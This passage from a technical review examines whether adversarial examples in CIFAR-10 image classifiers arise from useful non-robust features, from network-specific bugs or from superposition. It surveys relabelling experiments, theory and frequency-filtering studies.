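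Subtracting 23.5 from 63.3 does not give the accuracy due to non-robust features, because many of the test images that the ten features classify correctly might also be easy to classify from fragile patterns. Goh describes 23.5% as a weak lower bound, because non-linear features from a robust deep network might reveal more leakage. But Goh proved robustness for a budget of 0.25, and PGD altered the images with a budget of 0.5. Some of the ten features might not be robust at the larger budget, in which case their contribution would not be leakage.

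The result for D_det is more important because the argument for non-robust features relies mostly on it. Engstrom and colleagues reply to Goh that they designed D_det to control for leakage. The control is not quite as strict with ten classes as with two. The shift in labels turns dogs into "frogs" and ships into "trucks", and in eight of the ten classes an animal keeps an animal label or a vehicle keeps a vehicle label. A network could therefore learn from visible content that animals usually have animal labels. But a classifier that could only tell animals from vehicles, and guessed among the labels that D_det gives to each group, would score about 16%. Coarse visible features might still help a network that also uses fragile ones, by ruling out some wrong answers, but they cannot produce 43.7% alone.

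### Learning from a classifier's mistakes

A network can also learn from wrong labels when nobody has altered the images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training set), reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test set. Wallace used it to relabel all 50,000 training images and discarded those it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 images with wrong labels. A second ResNet-18, trained from scratch on these images for 50 epochs, scored 49.7% on the test set.

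Wallace explains this as a form of distillation, which means training one network (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) so that the student behaves like the teacher. The teacher's mistakes reflect what it has learned. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a teacher that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse on grass "frog". The student never sees a correctly labelled frog, but it can still learn from such mistakes to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs in the test set.

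The pictures can even come from a different dataset. In another experiment, Wallace trained a small network to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. This network then labelled the pictures in FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing, as if they were digits, so a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and their digit labels scored 91.04% on MNIST's test set. When Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures to match the digits' mean and variance, the score rose to 94.5%.

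Wallace concludes that the experiments on D_rand and D_det are a special case of learning from a classifier's errors, and that such learning does not require adversarial changes. This makes the original results less remarkable. If a network can learn to recognise digits from mislabelled clothes, learning to recognise cats from mislabelled dogs is not by itself evidence of imperceptible features.

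But the experiments differ in how the teacher's knowledge reaches the student. In Wallace's sets, the teacher supplies the labels, and it may label a horse on grass "frog" because of something anyone can see. In D_rand and D_det, chance or a fixed rule determines the labels, so they contain no information about what the teacher has learned. The teacher affects only the pixel values, within the budget. Wallace's 49.7% could come entirely from robust features such as background colour. That explanation does not work for D_det, where most robust features that distinguish the classes lead to wrong answers.

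### Copying a network or learning its features

Engstrom and colleagues accept that something like distillation takes place, but deny that this counts against them. They first rule out the idea that the altered images encode the teacher's weights. A ResNet-50's weights would be of no use to a network with a different arrangement of layers, yet other architectures also learned from D_det. Ilyas and colleagues also got the same results from D_R and D_NR, the sets of rebuilt images, when they trained architectures other than the one used to make the images. So what passes from teacher to student must be the features that the teacher uses, which Engstrom and colleagues say was their hypothesis all along. They add that ordinary training could be described as distillation too, with the people who labelled the photographs as the teachers.

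Their main argument is again that a classifier trained on the altered images could not do well on unaltered photographs if the classifier that altered them had passed on only features that have nothing to do with cats or trucks.

They also doubt that a student can copy a deep network from its outputs alone, even on many images. Outputs on d + 1 random points are enough to determine a linear classifier with d inputs. But deep networks can fit any labelling of a whole training set, so very different networks could agree on all the training images. Engstrom and colleagues mention that other researchers failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. This is a good argument against an exact copy, but a student does not need one to score 44% or 63%, and Wallace's clothing experiment comes fairly close to a complete copy on an easier task.

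Their remaining evidence is Nakkiran's set of altered images. The teacher gives these images the intended labels, but a new network trained on them learns almost nothing. This shows that the teacher's agreement with the labels is not enough, since otherwise the set should have worked as well as D_det. However, Nakkiran chose changes that would not affect other networks, so the set is weak evidence about ordinary adversarial changes.

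Part of Wallace's objection still holds. A student's accuracy depends on the teacher's knowledge as well as on the images, and the teacher got that knowledge from correct labels. The experiments therefore show that the features, once isolated, help to classify photographs that neither network has trained on, but not that a network could have discovered the same features without a trained classifier to isolate and exaggerate them. The objection does not provide another explanation for why D_det produces the true classes more often than the shifted ones.

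### How small changes can summarise a training set

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) worked out mathematically why changes designed to fool one classifier contain so much information about the classes, for a very simple network. The network has one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1, and trains for an unlimited time in infinitely small steps. The training images must also be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero. The inner product, written ⟨x, z⟩, is the sum of the products of the two images' corresponding pixel values, and it serves as a crude measure of similarity.

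Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by other researchers shows that the trained network classifies a new image z by the sign of

Σ λ_k y_k ⟨x_k, z⟩

where the sum runs over all N training images x_k with labels y_k, and the λ_k are positive weights. The network in effect compares z with every training image, adding its similarity to images of class +1 and subtracting its similarity to images of class −1. This is the same as taking the inner product of z with a single image-sized list of numbers:

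q = Σ λ_k y_k x_k

The quickest way to push an image towards a target label t (also +1 or −1) is to add ε · t · u, where u is q scaled to length 1. Every adversarial change is therefore a small positive or negative multiple of a weighted sum of all the training images. It may look like noise to a person because it superimposes thousands of images.

A simplified calculation shows how a student recovers q. Suppose that it learns by multiplying each altered image by its label and adding up the results:

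Σ t_n (x_n + ε t_n u) = Σ t_n x_n + N ε u

Each label is +1 or −1, so t_n² is always 1, and the changes all add up in the same direction, u. The photographs largely cancel, because with random labels about half of them are added and half subtracted. If the pixel values are all around 0.5, each photograph, as a list of 3,072 numbers, has a length of about 28, which is 56 times the length of a change with ε = 0.5. But the length of a randomly signed sum grows with √N, so 50,000 photographs add up to a length of only about 6,200, while the changes add up to 25,000.

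In their full analysis, Kumano and colleagues find that the student agrees with the teacher on almost every test image when the labels are random and the training set is large. For an image that weakly resembles all the training images, the changes have a larger effect than the mislabelled photographs, by a factor that grows with √N. The exceptions are images that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

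With reversed labels, the two-class version of D_det, every t_n is −y_n. If we also set all the weights λ_k equal to 1, the student's sum becomes

N (ε − m) u

where m is the average of y · ⟨u, x⟩ over the training images. In other words, m measures how strongly the feature ⟨u, x⟩ agrees with the correct label before any attack. The student learns the right rule if ε is larger than m, and the reversed rule if ε is smaller. But ε is also the most by which an attacker can lower y · ⟨u, x⟩, so ε exceeds m exactly when the worst-case average is below zero. That is the definition of a non-robust feature. In this simplified model, then, a student can learn the correct classes from reversed labels only if the feature is non-robust, whereas with random labels it can learn robust and non-robust features alike. Goh found the corresponding difference between D_det and D_rand.

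Kumano and colleagues show that when labels are reversed, the influence of the photographs and the influence of the changes grow at the same rate, so neither is guaranteed to outweigh the other as the dataset grows. To reach a more definite result, they assume that standard classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features, citing experiments by others. For D_det, they therefore assume much of what the experiment was meant to test.

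### How far the theory applies to CIFAR-10

The orthogonality condition cannot hold for CIFAR-10. It implies that no training image is a weighted sum of the others, but a space of 3,072 dimensions can contain at most 3,072 such images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The condition also requires the perturbation budget to shrink as the training set grows, but researchers do not shrink it in practice.

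Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped both restrictions. Their version allows any distribution of images, any perturbation budget and any training time, and it uses an ordinary one-step attack. But it requires a hidden layer so wide that each of its weights barely moves during training. The required width grows with the square of the number of inputs, and that square is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10, though a width of about 100 was enough in their tests on artificial data.

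The change to an image x_n is again close to a weighted sum of the training images, but now the weights depend on x_n:

Σ y_k Φ(x_n, x_k) x_k + a remainder

Φ is always positive and is larger for training images that are more like x_n, so different photographs receive different changes, as in real attacks. The remainder matters less as the number of inputs and the training time increase.

The main theorem then gives three conditions under which student and teacher classify an image in the same way. Kumano and colleagues approximate each network by a simpler formula. Both formulas must give a value far enough from zero, and the two values must have the same sign. Much of the result depends on this last condition, which is already a form of agreement between student and teacher. They show that it holds when the image's similarities to the training images point consistently towards one class,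 but not how often this is true of photographs. More inputs always make the conditions easier to meet, while larger changes, more training images and longer training help only up to a point.

Their experiments for this theorem use artificial data, the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST, and T-shirts and ankle boots from FashionMNIST, but not CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that a two-layer network can only use low-level features, essentially the training images, whereas deep networks are thought to build more abstract ones. The theory shows that learning from adversarial changes is possible without any mysterious mechanism, but it does not describe what a ResNet-50 learns from D_det.

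### Altered noise

If adversarial changes contain enough information about the classes, a student should be able to learn from them even without a photograph underneath. Kumano and colleagues tested this in their study of orthogonal data by adding the changes to pictures of random noise and giving each picture the attack's target label. Noise has no ears, wheels or backgrounds that could correlate with the labels. Their theorem for noise is stronger than the one for photographs. With enough inputs and enough altered noise pictures, the student should agree with the teacher on almost any image.

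They trained deep networks on altered noise and on altered photographs, using a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) for CIFAR-10 and a six-layer network for the two simpler datasets. They tried changing only a few pixels, as well as the usual L2 and L∞ changes. The table shows accuracy on each dataset's ordinary test set, where guessing gives 10%.

| Type of change | CIFAR-10 photographs, random labels | CIFAR-10 photographs, shifted labels | Noise, tested on CIFAR-10 | Noise, tested on MNIST | Noise, tested on FashionMNIST |
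|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.9% | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| L2 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% | 27.9% | 30.2% |
| L∞ | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.7% | 31.9% | 26.2% |

The results for CIFAR-10 photographs confirm the original effect with another architecture. The 42.8% accuracy for L2 changes with shifted labels is close to the 43.7% Ilyas and colleagues obtained. In the random condition, Kumano and colleagues never gave an image its own class as the target, so visible features were slightly misleading, but the student still reached 77.1%.

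Networks trained on altered noise learned something about digits and clothes, but nothing about CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise differs too much from photographs for the networks to extract features that work on both. This is plausible, and it fits with an earlier result: Ilyas and colleagues got lower accuracy from D_NR when they rebuilt its images from noise.

It also exposes a gap in the theory. In the simplest model, every change points along the same direction u, so the underlying picture makes no difference. In a deep network, the most effective change depends on the picture, and a change that makes the teacher classify noise as a cat may have little to do with the patterns in photographs of cats. On CIFAR-10, a student seems to need the teacher's responses to real images. Those images don't have to show the CIFAR-10 classes, since Fowl and colleagues got 30% to 41%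 accuracy using photographs of house numbers.

### Does a recovered feature have to exist in natural photographs?

A student network can agree with its teacher even when there are no features to learn. Wallace placed 32 random points in a square, assigned each point one of two labels at random, and trained a small teacher network until it got all of them right. Wallace then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each direction to change the teacher's answers, and trained a student on the moved points with those wrong answers as labels. The student gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Because those labels were random, no rule could have predicted them for new points, so the student had recovered part of what the teacher had memorised.

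Kumano and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. They trained a teacher on random noise with random labels, so here too the labels had no pattern that would extend to new pictures. They then trained a student on 10,000 other noise pictures, altered using the teacher. When each picture had 10,000 values, the student gave 99% of the teacher's training pictures their original labels, compared with about 50% for a student trained on unaltered noise. With 100 values per picture, the student's figure was 63%.

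In both cases, the researchers tested the student on the teacher's training data. Details the teacher had only memorised from that data would help little on the CIFAR-10 test set, so a student that scores 43.7% there must have learned at least one useful feature.

That feature is harder to describe in a photograph. In the theory, the change added to a picture is a faint version of q, which is roughly the sum of one class's images minus the sum of the other's. For ships and frogs, q might be mostly blue with a darker shape in the middle. It would be almost invisible when added to a picture at a strength of 0.5, but the same blue might fill half the frame in a photograph of a ship. A student could therefore learn a feature from imperceptible changes and then apply it to clearly visible content. Kumano and colleagues state that they do not consider whether the features in the changes are robust.

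Evidence that the features are also fragile in photographs has to come from the shifted labels. With those labels, the student would mostly have learned to associate a strong visible feature, such as the blue of the sea, with the wrong class.

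## Do adversarial changes always work through useful features?

A network trained on D_det learned the true classes from PGD's changes even though the labels were wrong, so those changes must contain some useful signal. But a network may also have weaknesses unrelated to what cats or trucks look like, and an attacker could exploit those instead. Ilyas and colleagues accept this in the revised version of their paper, citing examples Nakkiran made for CIFAR-10.

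### Attacks that fool only one network

Making a picture of a dog slightly bluer should help an attacker get a classifier to label it "airplane", because airplanes usually appear against a blue sky. Nakkiran suspected that PGD mixes changes like this, which are related to airplanes, with changes that affect only the network under attack.

To separate adversarial changes that work through useful features from those that don't, Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting weights. The attack lowers the sum of the attacked network's error for "airplane" and the average error of the other ten for "dog". A blue tint would affect all eleven networks, so the attack tends to avoid it.

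Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a new ResNet-18 that was not used in the search. In the table below, an attack counts as transferring if the new network also predicts the target class.

| Attack | Budget | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | L∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
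| Nakkiran's | L2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran's attack fools its target network almost as often as PGD does. So for nearly every image, some change within these budgets exploits a weakness that other networks trained the same way on the same data don't share.

Nakkiran also repeated the D_det experiment with both kinds of change. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two and gives the average share of answers that went to each of the eight remaining classes.

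| Changes used in training | True labels | Shifted labels | Each other class, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% | 2.7% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% | 4.9% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% | 3.3% |

When trained on images with Nakkiran's changes, the new network recognised the visible content but assigned it the wrong class, following its training labels. It chose the true class no more often than any unrelated class, so it seems to have learned nothing useful from the changes.

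The attack also rewards changes that increase the other ten networks' confidence in "dog", so it may add faint dog patterns to a picture now labelled "frog". This would make the new network more likely to get the classes wrong. Random labels avoid this problem because the original class no longer predicts the label. With random labels, Crawford and colleagues got 11.3% accuracy, close to chance, which suggests that the changes contain almost no signal for the target class.

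### How strong is the signal in ordinary changes?

The rows for ordinary PGD are less favourable to Ilyas and colleagues than their own results, which were 43.7% accuracy on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Engstrom and colleagues used this gap to answer Nakkiran's suggestion that useful features merely leak into the changes. They argue that if the leak were small, the network would still rely mainly on the visible content, and that it does not. But in Nakkiran's L∞ version, the network does rely mainly on the visible content, with 40.4% accuracy on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones. In the L2 version, accuracy is higher on the true labels, but by only six percentage points.

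The difference in budgets doesn't easily explain the results. Nakkiran's L2 budget of 2.5 is five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed, and a larger budget should let PGD reverse more features and so strengthen the fragile signal. The L∞ norm can't be the whole reason either, since Kumano and colleagues got 51.5% on the true labels with L∞ changes. Nakkiran used 10 steps of PGD instead of 100 and a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50. Either choice might matter, as might details of training.

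Whether a useful signal exists does not depend on which label the network chooses most often. Even in the L∞ version, the network chose the true class about five times as often as the average unrelated class. The replication instead casts doubt on the broader claim that networks favour fragile patterns over visible ones when the two conflict. Whether they do seems to depend on the set-up.

Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's examples. They point out that better training methods might remove adversarial examples if all of them came from accidental defects. But if some come from patterns that help with classification, a network without any defects will still be vulnerable unless something stops it from using those patterns.

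### Vulnerability without any fragile signal

Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset on which a network becomes vulnerable to adversarial changes, although nothing in the data requires it. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (values near +1) or all black (values near −1). Each value includes random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the images are mislabelled.

This problem is easy to solve robustly. A classifier that checks whether the picture is light or dark gives the same answer after any L∞ change of less than 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. An L∞ change of 0.01 could then reverse its answer on almost every test image.

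The likely reason is that the network had to memorise the wrong labels. Among thousands of nearly identical white squares, it had to label about one in ten "black", and only their noise distinguished them from the rest. Its output therefore had to change sharply between very similar images. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust. Nakkiran says the effect requires both the image noise and the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues add that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this dataset without wrong labels or overfitting.

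It is unclear how much this contributes to vulnerability on CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's team checked every label, so the label error rate is presumably far below 10%. Memorised errors cannot explain the D_det result, because a quirk one network picked up from a few wrong labels would not help another network recognise unaltered test images.

### A definition that admits too much

The squares expose a problem with the formal definition of a non-robust feature. Under that definition, any function of the image qualifies if it correlates with the label and small changes to the image reverse the correlation. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every data distribution has features that satisfy it. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on every image that can occur in the distribution.

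To see how this works for the squares, let f be +1 for light pictures and −1 for dark ones. Let f′ equal f if every pixel value has a magnitude between 0.9 and 1.1, and −f otherwise. Every square in the dataset meets this condition, so f and f′ agree on all of them. But each square has 3,072 values, and at least one is almost certain to lie within 0.01 of the edge of the range. An attacker can push that value over the edge and reverse the sign of f′. With 10% of the labels wrong, the average of y · f′(x) is 0.8 on unaltered squares and −1 under attack, so f′ is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition.

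We learn nothing about the squares from f′. It is fragile because of how it treats pictures that never occur, and we can add the same defect to any feature of any dataset. So the claim that CIFAR-10 "has non-robust features" is trivially true unless we restrict which functions count, for instance to those that networks learn. Nakkiran makes this point when objecting that the definition depends heavily on the family of classifiers considered.

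Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raises a different objection, using features simple enough to analyse exactly. Each is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights a, divided by its standard deviation s over the dataset:

f(x) = a·x / s

(The pixel values are first shifted to have mean zero.) Under L2 changes of size up to ε, the worst-case correlation with the label is then

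E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖ / s

The first term is the feature's usefulness, and the second is its fragility. Fragility is large when natural images vary little in the direction of a, because a small change to the pixels is then large relative to that variation.

Goh calculated the usefulness and robustness of features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, taking as features the main directions in which the pictures vary. Fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction was clearly both useful and fragile. Goh then constructed useful but fragile features in two ways.

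One way to build a useful non-robust feature is to add up all the directions below a certain level of robustness, giving each the sign of its correlation with the label. Together the directions predict the label, although each is almost useless alone, much like the 3,072 weak inputs in the artificial example by Tsipras and colleagues. Goh considers this the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The method uses only labelled photographs and addition, with no deep network, which partly answers the worry that the patterns in D_det depend on a trained classifier. However, Goh measured usefulness by correlation within the dataset, not by accuracy on held-out images.

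The other way is to mix a useful robust feature with a fragile feature that predicts nothing. Suppose that r has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and u has none, that the two are independent, and that one small change can lower y · r by 0.1 and y · u by 3. Their mixture, scaled to variance one, is

f = (r + u) / √2

The mixture's correlation with the label is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. Under attack, this falls to (0.8 − 3.1)/√2, or about −1.63. The mixture therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although its usefulness comes entirely from r and its fragility entirely from u. If networks learned only mixtures like this, their fragility would be avoidable, and no fragile patterns would be worth learning.

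Mixtures alone cannot explain the D_det result. PGD can reverse u but not r, so a network that learned only from mixtures would link r to the wrong classes and score below chance. The network trained on D_det scored 43.7%.

The experiment shows that CIFAR-10 contains at least some fragile signals of the interesting kind, but the definition is still too broad. It also covers f′ and the mixture, with no way to tell them apart from such signals. One might require a non-robust feature to remain useful after subtracting everything that robust features predict, but nobody has the complete list of robust features this would take. Goh describes a better definition as an open problem, and Ilyas and colleagues agree. In practice, then, the term's meaning comes from the experiments: a non-robust feature is a fragile signal that one network can isolate and another can learn and apply to unaltered images.

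### Sorting adversarial examples

Nakkiran had to design a special attack to avoid useful features. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary PGD avoids them even though it isn't designed to. They call an adversarial example a "bug" if it fools the classifier without adding or removing predictive features of the data.

To identify bugs, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' outputs. They then measure how far this average moves when the attacker alters the image, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two lists of probabilities. Since some networks give more confident answers than others, they divide the result by the typical distance between unaltered images of the two classes:

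score = distance(original, altered) / typical distance between the two classes

Suppose a picture of a dog is altered so that the attacked network sees a cat. A score of 1 means that the copies' responses to the original and altered pictures differ as much as their responses to a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means that the alteration hardly changes the copies' responses, so it exploits something peculiar to the attacked network.

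Crawford and colleagues applied this to ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the models using 100 steps of PGD under L∞ budgets and counted only successful attacks. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10.

| L∞ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
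| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

For a standard network, 64.3% of successful attacks at the smallest budget, 1/255, are bugs by this measure, and almost none are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a predictive feature, but that PGD tends to alter predictive features when the budget is large enough. Attacks at 1/255 succeeded on only a minority of images, as the network still classified 66.5% of the test set correctly. Lowering the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share of bugs at 1/255 to 23.1%.

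Two further results suggest that the score reflects a real difference. Crawford and colleagues took altered images and applied the same kinds of small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. Images made with ordinary PGD and a budget of 16/255 kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the original class 85.7% of the time. Such bugs seem to occupy a very small region around the altered image, so almost any further change undoes them.

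The other result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights at which the error stays low even if the weights shift slightly. It reduced the share of bugs considerably, as the table shows. But the average L2 change needed to alter predictive features stayed at 0.38, the same as for standard training, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This difference would be hard to explain if bugs and easily altered predictive features had the same cause.

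That figure of 0.38 is below the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used for D_det, so PGD probably had enough room to alter predictive features in most images. But the change needed varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so some images in D_det may contain little beyond bugs.

Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale, and that their method assumes that copies of a network learn much the same features. A more basic problem is that the score measures whether other networks react to a change, not whether the change involves anything useful. Networks with the same design and training data could share a defect. Crawford and colleagues would count that defect as a feature of the data, and would count a useful pattern that only one network had learned as a bug.

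### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another explanation attributes adversarial examples to a defect that networks share in how they store information. Each layer has a fixed number of units, but a network may need to represent many more properties of its inputs than it has units in a layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how small networks do this. The networks give each property its own direction in the space of activations, but the directions cannot all be at right angles when there are more properties than dimensions. Researchers call this superposition and call the properties "features", although here a feature need not predict the label.

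Overlapping directions interfere. If "furry" and "metallic" overlap slightly, a metallic object also registers as slightly furry. This does little harm when only a few features are active at once, and networks can learn to ignore weak readings. But an attacker can make many features slightly active together. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "furry" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the reading for "furry" goes up by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, which could be as high as the reading for a real animal. The arithmetic resembles the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, but here the vulnerability comes from the way the network encodes its features, so even a feature that is robust in the photographs could become fragile inside the network.

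Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability rose along with superposition in their small networks, but hesitated to say how much of it superposition causes in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause, perhaps the main one. They trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the network packed in, and the more an attack could distort its output. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and robust networks had about half as much interference between features.

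Vulnerability did not track superposition exactly. It dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and some robust networks withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conclude that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence for photographs is less direct, and it comes from ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, not CIFAR-10. Nobody can count the features in such a network exactly, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The activations of robust networks were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial examples made with PGD also activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many dictionary entries as ordinary images in most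 layers, and 2.8 times as many in the last.

One would also expect these results if Ilyas and colleagues are right. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so a robust network may have fewer features to represent. Lower superposition would then be a by-product of greater robustness, not necessarily its cause. To settle the matter, researchers would have to reduce superposition directly in a real image classifier and see whether the classifier became more robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot do this.

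### Superposition on CIFAR-10

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by controlling the number of dimensions. They began with an artificial task in which each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than classes. The correct class can always be computed from the input, so they could check that an attack had not changed it.

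For this network, they derived the most effective change for moving an input from class j to class k:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions that represent the two classes. The changes PGD found were close to this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be an exact match). When the layer had as many units as classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

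The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes were uncorrelated in the training data, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Networks can therefore share a weakness because similar data led them to store features in similar ways, even if the attack does not exploit a fragile predictive pattern. This complicates the method of Crawford and colleagues, which treats a change's effect on other networks as evidence that the change involves features of the data.

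Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small patches, on CIFAR-10. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. In one case, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

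| Units in the narrow layer | Test accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction is very good with two units for ten classes but poor with ten units. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have hundreds of units in their last layer, so overlap between ten classes need not be a problem for them. Stevinson and colleagues reply that training can leave most of those units redundant. In a network without the narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. At the weakest weight decay setting, the correlation was again low. These tests concern only the last layer, and the many features in earlier layers may overlap much more. Stevinson and colleagues claim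 that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

A direct challenge comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. To check this, they also trained sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring how well the activations could be rebuilt. If p_i is the share of total activation that goes to dictionary entry i, the effective number of features is

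F = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i )

Fifty equally active entries give F = 50, while rarely used entries add little to F. Dividing F by the number of units gives the degree of superposition.

Adversarial training sometimes reduced F and sometimes increased it. On simple image datasets of digits and clothing, F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a full-width ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the later ones gained many. A network can therefore become more robust while gaining features, which contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis.

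The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may be smaller than it looks. Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features when a small network faces a hard task, such as a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Both groups also rely on sparse autoencoders, whose feature counts depend on settings such as dictionary size. And the total number of features could rise while the network rearranges them so that the overlaps do less damage, which would fit what Gorton and Lewis observed in their small networks.

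Superposition alone does not explain the D_det result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes activate interfering combinations of useful features, so a network trained on those changes learns something useful. But a property that only overlaps with "frog" inside one network, and is no more common in photographs of frogs than in other photographs, would not have helped a new network reach 43.7% accuracy. Some of the patterns must therefore predict the class in the photographs themselves. Superposition could still explain why faint traces of these patterns affect a classifier so strongly.

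## How much do ordinary classifiers use such signals in unaltered images?

The relabelling experiments show that a network can learn the classes from faint patterns, but they don't measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on those patterns. To measure that, researchers have to remove or isolate parts of unaltered photographs.

The results depend on whether researchers retrain the network after removing a signal. Suppose that the cats in CIFAR-10 have both pointed ears and a faint fur texture, and that either would be enough to identify most of them. A network that used the texture would fail if someone removed it from the test images. But a new network trained on images without the texture would learn to use the ears and lose little accuracy. The first network would therefore rely heavily on the texture, even though the ears could easily replace it.

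### Separating coarse from fine detail

One way to remove faint detail is to filter an image's spatial frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. The broad waves, or low frequencies, give the overall layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground. The narrow ones, or high frequencies, give sharp edges, textures and pixel-level detail. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 of these components in each colour. Researchers arrange them in a square with the lowest frequencies in the middle and draw a circle of radius r around the centre. A low-pass filter deletes everything outside the circle, and a high-pass filter deletes everything inside it. The two resulting images add up to the original:

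x = x_low + x_high

Most of the variation in natural photographs is in the low frequencies. A photograph therefore looks much the same after moderate low-pass filtering, while a high-pass-filtered version can be nearly invisible.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, applied a low-pass filter of radius 11 to CIFAR-10, which keeps about 37% of the frequency components. They made a second version of the dataset by deleting a random tenth of the components, the same ones in every image. They trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested it on all of them. The table gives the accuracies, converted from the error rates they report.

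| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 94.78% | 76.63% | 88.74% |
| Low-pass | 93.65% | 92.93% | 82.91% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.53% | 65.81% | 94.10% |
| All three together | 94.63% | 92.75% | 93.70% |

Removing fine detail from photographs lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 18 percentage points. A network trained without fine detail scored only about one point lower than the ordinary network on normal photographs. So the ordinary network seems to use fine detail heavily, although a network can be trained to be almost as accurate without it.

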